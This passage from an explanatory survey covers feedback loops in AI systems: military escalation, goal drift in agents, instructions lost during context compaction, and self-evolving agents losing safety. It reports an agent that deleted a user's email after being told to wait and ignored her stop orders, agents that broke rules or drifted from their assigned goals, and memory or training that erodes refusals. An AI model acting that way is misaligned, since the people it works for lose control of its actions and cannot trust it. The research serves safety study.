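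There have been near misses but no clear example of the full chain. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the case to show the danger of trusting a machine's warning, but notes that the system did not use machine learning. The incident also involved one machine and one person, rather than two automated systems responding to each other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not automatically evidence for the whole path.

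Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt the danger. Armed forces want weapons that work, test them heavily and dislike giving up control, especially of nuclear weapons. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. He concludes that there is no empirical evidence to settle the dispute over nuclear weapons, because their integration with AI is still at too early a stage. He expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate.

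Fear of machine speed could cause harm even if no runaway exchange happened. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours, with no time to deliberate, might decide in peacetime that they will launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or give local commanders the authority to fire them. Horowitz regards both arrangements as less stable.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers another route to war between great powers, through autonomous weapons that their allies use in proxy wars. Such a weapon might misidentify a target and hit a great power's own forces. The paper rates this pathway "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of war between great powers, but leaves several counterarguments unresolved. Great powers can deny involvement in a proxy war, which may slow escalation, and they repeatedly calmed crises during the Cold War. The pressure to escalate may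 still have been high in those crises, because strong efforts to calm a crisis can offset it.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of the trading pause. Countries would agree on a measure of escalation, based for example on the number of combatants and the range of weapons in use. If that measure rose too quickly, software in each side's systems would pause or reduce offensive action while surveillance continued. Such a pause would have to bind both sides. The American rule that an autonomous weapon must break off an engagement that exceeds its intended limits restrains only American weapons. An aggressor might still achieve its aims while staying just below the threshold, or ignore the pause while its opponent obeyed it.

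Horowitz suggests a more modest agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about their autonomous military systems. This could help after a single unintended strike, when one government knows that its weapon malfunctioned and the other has to decide whether to believe it, but it could not interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds.

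## Language-model agents that correct course within a task

Trading programs and opposing armies respond to one another, but a language-model agent working alone responds mostly to the results of its own last step. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The agent repeats a short cycle:

1. The model reads its context, which is all the text it receives as input, and writes a plan and a command.
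2. Ordinary software runs the command, for example a test of the calendar.
3. The software adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer text, judges whether the fix worked, and either finishes or revises its plan and tries again.

*Slipstream* (2026) describes this cycle as the way modern agents handle long tasks. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two influential designs. ReAct keeps the model's reasoning in the context to guide its next action, and Reflexion has the agent review a failed attempt and store the lesson for the next one.

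The model's weights stay the same throughout, but changes to the text in its context are enough to change what the agent does. Once the context contains a note that the date parser is fine, the model will probably stop searching the parser, even if the note is wrong. A thermostat's sensor cannot change its set point, but an agent's instructions share the context with its readings and the record of its earlier actions. A long record can therefore weaken the influence of the instructions or push them out of the context.

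### Outside evidence and second thoughts

An agent that runs a test gets information from outside the model. If a calendar app still crashes after the agent's fix, the fix failed, however good it looked. An agent can also check its work by rereading it, but then it relies on the same model that made the mistake to find it.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, criticise their answers and answer again, up to twice. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, and GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. In the other version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and its score fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4 was steadier, but its score on school mathematics still fell from 95.5%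 to 89%.

Even the improvement to 89.7% is weak evidence of skill. The questions have five options, so a model told its answer is wrong can guess among the other four, and then among the remaining three. Random guessing would fix half the errors in two rounds and bring the score to 87.9%.

A simple formula shows why the scores fell without outside help. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

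$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

If 95.5% of a model's first answers are right, a review that corrects 21% of the wrong answers but makes 1% of the right ones wrong produces no net gain. The more accurate the first answers are, the more reliable the review has to be to improve them.

Newer models do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their own answers without outside feedback. One set of questions consisted of SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Their solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Another set came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where checking an answer can be as hard as producing it.

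| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, after review | Expert test, first answer | Expert test, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (SAT) and 2.5 Pro (expert test) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

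On SAT, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the expert test, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose slightly only because about two thirds of its initial answers were wrong. At those rates, a model with initial accuracy above 37% would lose accuracy by reviewing its work.

Asking a model to review its answer can also prompt unnecessary changes. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell.

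Developers can train models to check themselves. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training even small models to judge their own solutions made them much better at it, and also better at correcting errors as they reasoned. Training them only to produce solutions did little to improve their checking and sometimes made it worse. So the claim in Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds in general. But this kind of training normally relies on problems with known answers, and it is unclear how far the skill carries over to tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

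Agents can often check their work by writing and running a test instead of relying on their own judgment. This catches slips but not misunderstandings of the task. If an agent takes 03/04 to mean 4 March when the customer means 3 April, it may write both the program and the test on that assumption, and the test will pass.

### Goals that shift during a long task

A test result can show an agent that its method is failing, but the agent also has to keep to its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, gave each agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received invented news stories and emails from investors that encouraged them to pursue a competing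 goal, such as profit, but never ordered them to change. Each goal required buying different stocks, so an agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

The drift score is the difference between two shares of the budget:

$$\text{drift} = \phi_{\text{no pressure}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}}$$

Here φ is the share of the agent's investment that goes to stocks that fit its assigned goal. If pressure reduces φ from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2.

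When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. With low emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" substantially reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks, even after 64 steps. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell the stocks they had bought for profit than by buying the wrong ones.

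Arike and colleagues suspect that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared, so text length alone does not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, the agent drifted more the more nonsense replies there were. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, each wrong purchase makes the next one more likely, because it adds another example to the context.

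A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the fund simulation with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using profit as the goal and a more explicit prompt. They also had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted for 30 steps, with its whole history in their context.

| Model | Under pressure for 30 steps | In the 10 steps after taking over |
|---|---|---|
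| GPT-4o mini | Drifted | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Continued the drift |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 | Almost no drift | Consistently returned to the goal |

Models "with reasoning" write out intermediate thoughts before they act. These results suggest that resisting pressure and recovering from drift are separate abilities. An agent that never drifts on its own may still continue a cheaper agent's drift when it takes over that agent's work.

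Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt partway through a run, as a supervisor might to correct an agent, to change the goal from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old one, which their earlier actions supported.

The score measures obedience to the instruction, whatever the instruction is. In another simulation, the agent managed an emergency room and was told to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that moved the sickest patients forward scored as drifting, although many people would want it to do that.

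### How a summary can lose an instruction

In those experiments the original goal stayed in the agent's context. In longer tasks it may not, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the text approaches that limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and replaces that part with the summary, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. *Slipstream* notes that many systems compact well before the window is full, because accuracy tends to fall as the text gets longer.

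In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined what summaries leave out. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no submitting unoriginal work. Although the request for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the one before, so an omitted rule is unlikely to return. Models that compact more often supply more of the later summaries, so these averages may overstate how quickly any one model loses rules.

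The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

On this benchmark, compacting more often made little difference to the agents' scores. The tests measure whether the finished program works, so they don't detect when the agent loses a rule about how to build it. However, the lost rules do not explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues saw, because it began before the first compaction.

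They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to find out what it is building, but an instruction not to touch the payment system may exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it from the files if the summary drops it.

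Agents sometimes break rules that are lost in compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what the rule prohibited. With the full conversation in view, no model broke its rule. After the conversation was compacted once into a summary, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a closer check of 81 sessions, agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 40% of those it omitted.

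The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Violations of company-specific rules rose most, from 0% to 50%, compared with 6% for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

Chen set a tight limit on the length of the compaction summary, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, because the software kept that message intact.

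### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, after she had told it to wait for her approval. She ran the agent on a Mac mini and controlled it by chat. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had asked OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. She wrote that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

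At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. One included a note about a "nuclear option" of trashing all emails older than 15 February except those on a list to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes.

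Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying Yue lost her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. If the agent moved them to Gmail's trash, as its note suggests, Yue would normally have had 30 days to restore them.

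This explanation comes from Yue, who was not sure it was complete. Someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to act on its own initiative. She replied that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed one.

An experiment modelled on the case shows that her explanation is plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 sessions in which an agent was instructed to suggest deletions and wait for approval. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction to wait was missing from 75 of the 100 compaction summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries included the instruction (8%).

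Repeating the order after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have persisted in those 13 because a summary can also change the task. In one example, a request to suggest deletions became a plan to delete promotional emails and spam. An agent following that plan would treat each deletion as progress.

*Compaction*, in OpenClaw's current documentation, says that the full conversation stays on disk and that compaction changes only what the model sees. Yue's order may therefore have remained on her computer while the agent acted without it. The documentation says that OpenClaw now keeps a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions, but that older details and pending requests can still be lost.

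### When the agent's speed is the problem

The emails in Yue's inbox could have waited for weeks. By 6:01 she had completed three of the four parts of response time, having noticed the problem, understood enough and decided to stop it. The fourth part, acting on that decision, was slow because the chat messages had no effect and the computer was out of reach.

An agent that deletes one email a second would delete 180 in the three minutes between Yue's first and last messages. At one every ten seconds, it would delete 18, and the owner would lose nothing from the slower pace. As with a coding agent that wipes a database, the person is too slow to intervene only because the agent acts so quickly.

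OpenClaw did have a built-in stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* cites readers who said a plain "stop" would have worked because the program recognises that word directly. Yue's messages were longer, so they probably reached the model as ordinary conversation, if they reached it at all while it was running commands. OpenClaw's *Changelog* for version 2026.2.24 adds "stop openclaw" and similar phrases, with or without exclamation marks, to catch emergency messages more reliably. A stop command that depends on exact wording is a weak safeguard because a frightened person is unlikely to remember it.

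Afterwards, Yue asked the agent what had happened. It acknowledged that it had broken her instruction and added a rule to its memory file that it must show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that the contents of this file effectively survive compaction. The agent's change to its own instructions would therefore carry over into later tasks.

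## Agents that change themselves between tasks

The rule that Yue's agent added to its memory was sensible, but nobody reviewed it before it took effect. Self-evolving agents change themselves in this way between tasks, without approval of each change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the process with one update rule:

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i,\ \tau_i,\ r_i)$$

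Here θ stands for the parts of the agent that can change: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order in which the agent's steps run). The record τ contains what the agent observed and did during the latest task. The feedback r may be a test result, a customer's rating or the agent's own assessment of its work. The function f uses θ, τ and r to produce the next version of the agent. Designers choose f to raise the agent's total score over many tasks, and that score usually measures only how well the agent performs them.

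*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule but sets three conditions. Some signal must steer the changes towards better performance, the changes must outlast the session, and the agent must decide for itself when and what to change. An agent that stores every conversation does not qualify, because nothing steers what it keeps. The paper adds that f can be part of θ. An agent that rewrites its own code may also rewrite the code that decides which changes to keep, including any safety check stored there.

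### What the changes gain and lose

Memory lets an agent reuse a method that worked, and a stored tool saves it from writing the same program twice. A better workflow gets more out of the same model, while new weights can improve the model itself. Shao and colleagues collected performance figures for four existing systems before and after such changes, and tested the safety of each:

| What changed | System | Performance before and after | Safety before and after |
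|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent | Fixed 46%, then 60%, of 50 software faults | Refused 99.4%, then 54.4%, of requests for malicious code |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding version | Solved 54.0%, then 72.6%, of a set of mathematics problems | Refused 31.3%, then 0.6%, of the same requests |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen | Completed 13.0%, then 40.5%, of tasks in a code editor | Acted unsafely in 39.5%, then 55.3%, of risky tasks |
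| Workflow | AFlow, which redesigns an agent's steps | Solved 81.6%, then 93.3%, of a set of programming problems | Refused 36.3%, then 5.6%, of the same requests |

The performance figures for Absolute Zero and SEAgent come from those systems' developers. In every row, a developer who tracked only performance would have seen an improvement.

### A coding agent that stopped refusing

SE-Agent used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights did not change. Over three rounds, the agent worked on ordinary software faults and condensed its experience into written strategies. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in its context and gave it 160 requests for malicious software such as viruses and ransomware. Without the strategies, it had refused 159 requests and produced one harmful program that counted as a success. With them, it refused 87 and produced 33 such programs (20.6%). For the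 other 40, it wrote something that did not count as a success.

The two prompts also differed in length. The first only called the model a helpful coding assistant, while the second added pages of strategies and urged the model to learn from them. A sceptic could therefore argue that any long prompt weakens a model's safety training.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents, built on seven models, gathered experience only from harmless tasks. With a fixed store of this experience, agents on every model carried out more harmful requests in all three sets of safety tests. In a second version, the memory kept growing during use, and the share of harmful browser tasks that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17% to 22%. The content of the experience mattered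 much more than its length. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the shares were 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to records of harmless tasks, which describe how to get things done but include no examples of declining. Retrieving more of these records at once made agents less safe, and safety did not recover even in runs of more than 800 steps.

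Some of this apparent loss of caution is a gain in competence. The researchers read the cases in which an agent's response had changed from safe to unsafe. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated household, they attributed 39% of these changes mainly to memory correcting the format of the model's output. In those cases, the agent had previously failed to carry out a dangerous instruction rather than refused it. On browser tasks, they attributed only 9% of the changes mainly to this correction.

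### What agents learn from ratings

An agent can also learn from its memory which actions earn high scores. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past interactions, three rated as successes and three as failures, followed by a new request. In one service case, refunds had earned high ratings and explanations had earned low ones. A customer then asked about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund. In a medical case where reassurance had scored well, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised someone with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

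None of the seven models acted unsafely without these memories, but with them the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. In one run that people also judged, the model judge counted 14 unsafe responses out of 40 for GPT-5 and 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 told the gunshot victim to call emergency services, reasoning that past patients had probably given emergency referrals low ratings because those patients did not need them.

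Across the models in that run, 90% of service responses were unsafe, compared with 31% of finance responses. Shao and colleagues suspect that an obvious crime or a threat to life triggers a model's safety training more strongly than a needless refund does.

The cases test how a model responds to a one-sided memory, not how often an agent acquires one. To study how an agent acquires such a memory, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. The safety of the agent's answers to ten test questions barely changed until round 60, then dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, so a single misplaced reward may have been enough to cause the drop.

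However, it is unclear what the simulated customers were rewarding. Under the instructions printed in the paper, the simulated rater gives high marks only to a salesperson who lies about a drone, which does not fit the refund scenario.

### Tools, weights and workflows

To test the tools that agents write for themselves, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive and could store the program it wrote to do so. The second archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite something outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The rate was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 56%, and highest for GPT-4o, at 76%. In some cases the stored tool was flawed, and in others it was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task needed.

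In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could identify patients.

These tests do not show that reusing tools makes agents less safe, because an agent writing new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Even the best model refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples. But agents were told to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, which discouraged them from inspecting the code and finding the problem.

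Changes to a model's weights reduced safety more slowly. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. The training problems contained nothing harmful, but the share of safe responses to a standard set of 400 harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four versions tested. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps.

Absolute Zero trains by reinforcement learning, in which correct solutions earn rewards. This method lowered one version's share of safe responses from 70.5% to 63.5%. When the researchers instead trained that version to imitate its correct solutions, the share fell to 52.25%. The loss of safety therefore does not depend on harmful training data or on reinforcement learning.

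AFlow's final workflow looked harmless. It made three separate attempts at each request and then chose among them. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of harmful requests, independently of the others, and the last step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. But the calculation explains how a workflow can lose most of its refusals without containing a harmful step.

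Shao and colleagues' remedies improved safety but did not restore it to its original level. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss, and did not reduce the number of faults it fixed. The same approach cut the unsafe rate in the ratings cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Brief safety training raised one self-trained model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%. A warning in AFlow's selection step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Asking agents to check outside code for danger produced the largest gain, raising one model's refusals from 7.28% to 69%.

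A language model judged most of these results. In the ratings cases, human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 responses from each model. The small, hand-written test sets are therefore probably a greater weakness than the judging.

### Newer models and wider tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies the same design, with 40 cases, to 11 newer models. The unsafe rates before and after adding memory include:

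| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40%, then 100% | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 50% | 0%, then 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50%, then 90% | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40%, then 70% | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 70% | 10%, then 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |

All the models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less safe. Claude's predecessor had acted unsafely in all ten service cases in Shao and colleagues' human-checked run, so the problem is not inevitable. But newer models are not always safer. GPT-5 had acted safely in all ten sales cases in that run, while GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in all ten. The sales cases are also a poor test of memory, because even without memory every model except Claude was unsafe in at least 40% of them.

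Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases, and Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary experience made it more likely to carry out harmful tasks. This may be because a model can detect a record that openly rewards bad advice more easily than the gradual effect of many harmless instructions.

In the same report, the rate of unsafe tool reuse is zero before self-evolution. That baseline means little because the measure counts only harm done with stored tools, which the agent does not yet have. The results for outside code are more informative. With a safety reminder, the share of malicious projects accepted fell from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2. Gemini could evidently detect most malicious projects but rarely did so without the reminder.

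*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour in its question-and-answer scenario fell substantially when agents answered the same questions without the memory shaped by earlier interactions.

Stored procedures can also carry a harmful request into later work. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a coding agent for a script that sends local settings files, which often hold passwords, to a team server. The user also asks it to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent writes a script that sends the settings to an outside address. Without the saved procedure, the agent handles the same request safely.

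Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, clearing everything between tasks except the saved procedures. All 21 wrote unsafe procedures, and 15 went on to cause harm during harmless tasks in a new session, which shows that harm can persist after a malicious request is gone. Learning also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so anyone choosing a method by performance alone would miss the danger. However, every combination used the same underlying model, and 9 of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, far more than ordinary users would send.

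Lin and colleagues consider this persistence the main difference between static and self-evolving agents. Resetting a static agent removes the effect of an attack, but a self-evolving agent may have written that effect into its memory, a tool or its weights. They divide the possible points of attack into 25 areas and judge that 17 have no effective defence. That count reflects their own ratings and mostly concerns deliberate attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, however, agents became less safe without an attacker.

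Experience can also make an agent more careful. When Zhao and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the memory, agents did less harm but also completed fewer harmless tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar effect on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours there and could edit the file containing their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's edited file to four models and ran 30 tests on each, using web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120.

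About a third of Moltbook's 100 most popular posts discussed safety, so the agents had been reading many warnings. One edited file is weak support for the idea that the effect of experience depends on its content.

### Losing old skills

Self-evolution can erode useful abilities as well as refusals. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks in three simulated industries. A model then rewrote the workflow whenever it failed at more complex tasks. Each check that the rewrites added was a reasonable response to some failure, but together the checks rejected valid actions and ended tasks that the agent could still have completed.

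With GPT-5.1 doing the rewriting, the final workflow completed 41.8% of simple tasks. A version that had to preserve key behaviour from the original completed 52.8%. It also did better on complex tasks (33.4% against 23.9%), so in this test preserving old skills did not hinder learning new ones. Yu and colleagues saw similar losses in agents that changed their skills, memory or weights. For example, in a skill library with limited space, lessons about number theory displaced useful ones about geometry.

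For small updates, they derive an approximation of the damage. Suppose the agent begins at its best on the old tasks, and an update changes its settings by Δ. Then

$$\text{added loss on old tasks} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

H describes how sharply performance on the old tasks worsens as each setting changes. For example, an agent might have two settings, with the old tasks depending only on the first, for which H is 4. Changing the second setting does no damage, but changing the first by 0.1 causes a loss of ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. Ten such changes in the same direction shift the setting by 1 and cause a total loss of 2, a hundred times the loss from the first change, so small early losses are a poor guide to later ones.

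The formula suits weights, which are numbers, better than workflows written in text. It may also explain why training on harmless problems weakens refusals. A model learns to refuse to write malware in earlier training, and practice at coding does nothing to preserve the weights those refusals depend on. Yu and colleagues measured task performance rather than refusals, but Shao and colleagues' self-training results fit this explanation.

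### When the weights keep changing

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system is released. Developers of leading models normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why many want to stop freezing the weights. A coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library released in March. It may also repeat a mistake on a company's code even after a hundred corrections. If its weights changed whenever users accepted or rejected its suggestions, it could learn to use the new library and stop repeating the mistake.

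In January 2026, the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached leading models. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an analysis published that August, still treated agents that freely update their weights in public use as a future possibility. But agents already learn through text. They keep notes between sessions, and several copies of a coding agent can share one instruction file.

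When a model's weights are frozen, the result of a safety test can hold until the next release. With continual learning, the model moves further from the tested version as people use it. The Initiative gives the example of users who object to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals. Many are telling the truth, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction gradually starts to give in when people object. The original test of its refusals then no longer applies, even though nobody has attacked the assistant. Any update can change the safety training because it isn't stored in a separate set of weights.

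If developers retest a model frequently to catch changes, the model could learn from the tests themselves. It might learn to recognise and pass them without becoming any safer.

The Initiative distinguishes changes to memory from changes to weights, because someone can delete a harmful document from memory but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Developers can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but they lose everything useful the model has learned since. Memory is easier to repair, but changes to it can still make a test out of date, as SE-Agent showed with frozen weights. In the refund simulation, a test at round 50 would have found nothing unusual, but its result would have been out of date by round 60, which is ten minutes later for an agent serving one customer a minute.

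An agent with a realistic memory is difficult to test, because testers can hardly invent the chains of events that months of real use create. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. Mao and colleagues' test, published in August, begins to fill that gap.

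### Three routes to changed goals

An agent that loses caution or skill may or may not also come to pursue different goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's goals could change.

The first is through training data that nobody has selected. Before release, developers can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and add others that reinforce good behaviour. After release, the agent trains on its own work, and that training is aimed at doing the job well. The analysis compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations.

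An agent may also change its goals by reasoning about them. It might find that being helpful conflicts with being harmless and decide that one always comes first. It might replace several values with a single broader principle, as some people move from everyday morality to maximising total welfare. Such a principle can lead to wider concern for others or to terrible acts. In a chat without memory, the conclusion is lost when the conversation ends, but an agent with memory can save it and act on it for months.

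This revives the dispute over whether an AI system would ever change its final goal. According to the analysis, an agent that can question its subgoals may come to question larger goals too, and developers may encourage such reflection so that a model's values become its own. The analysis acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether reflection would change an agent's values in this way, and it includes no experiment to settle the question.

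The third route is spread between copies. If many copies of an agent share a memory or weight updates, a goal that one acquires can reach the rest. Goals that involve influencing future copies have an advantage, because an agent that holds such a goal has a reason to pass it on. A goal can therefore become common without being useful to anyone. In the clearest cases so far, chatbots needed human help. They persuaded users to post text online that recreates the same persona in other chats. Caution spread among the Moltbook agents without such help, because they edited their own instructions after reading the network's posts.

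All three routes are more dangerous if updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from the tested version and if people cannot read those updates. Updates stored as text are easier to oversee, because a monitor can look for a changed goal in an agent's notes and a developer can delete it. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could reproduce what it has learned without copying the model's weights.

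Continual learning could also help with safety. Developers could correct an agent soon after it makes a mistake in real use, and an agent that remembers its past actions could describe them more fully, provided it is honest. Both benefits depend on people knowing where an agent stores what it learns. On Moltbook, OpenClaw agents stored what they had learned in six forms, including log files and changes to program code, so someone who read only their notes would have missed some of the changes.

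## Does self-correction lead back to the intended goal?

An agent that can learn a wrong goal might also correct it through further learning. Whether it does depends on the target it corrects towards.

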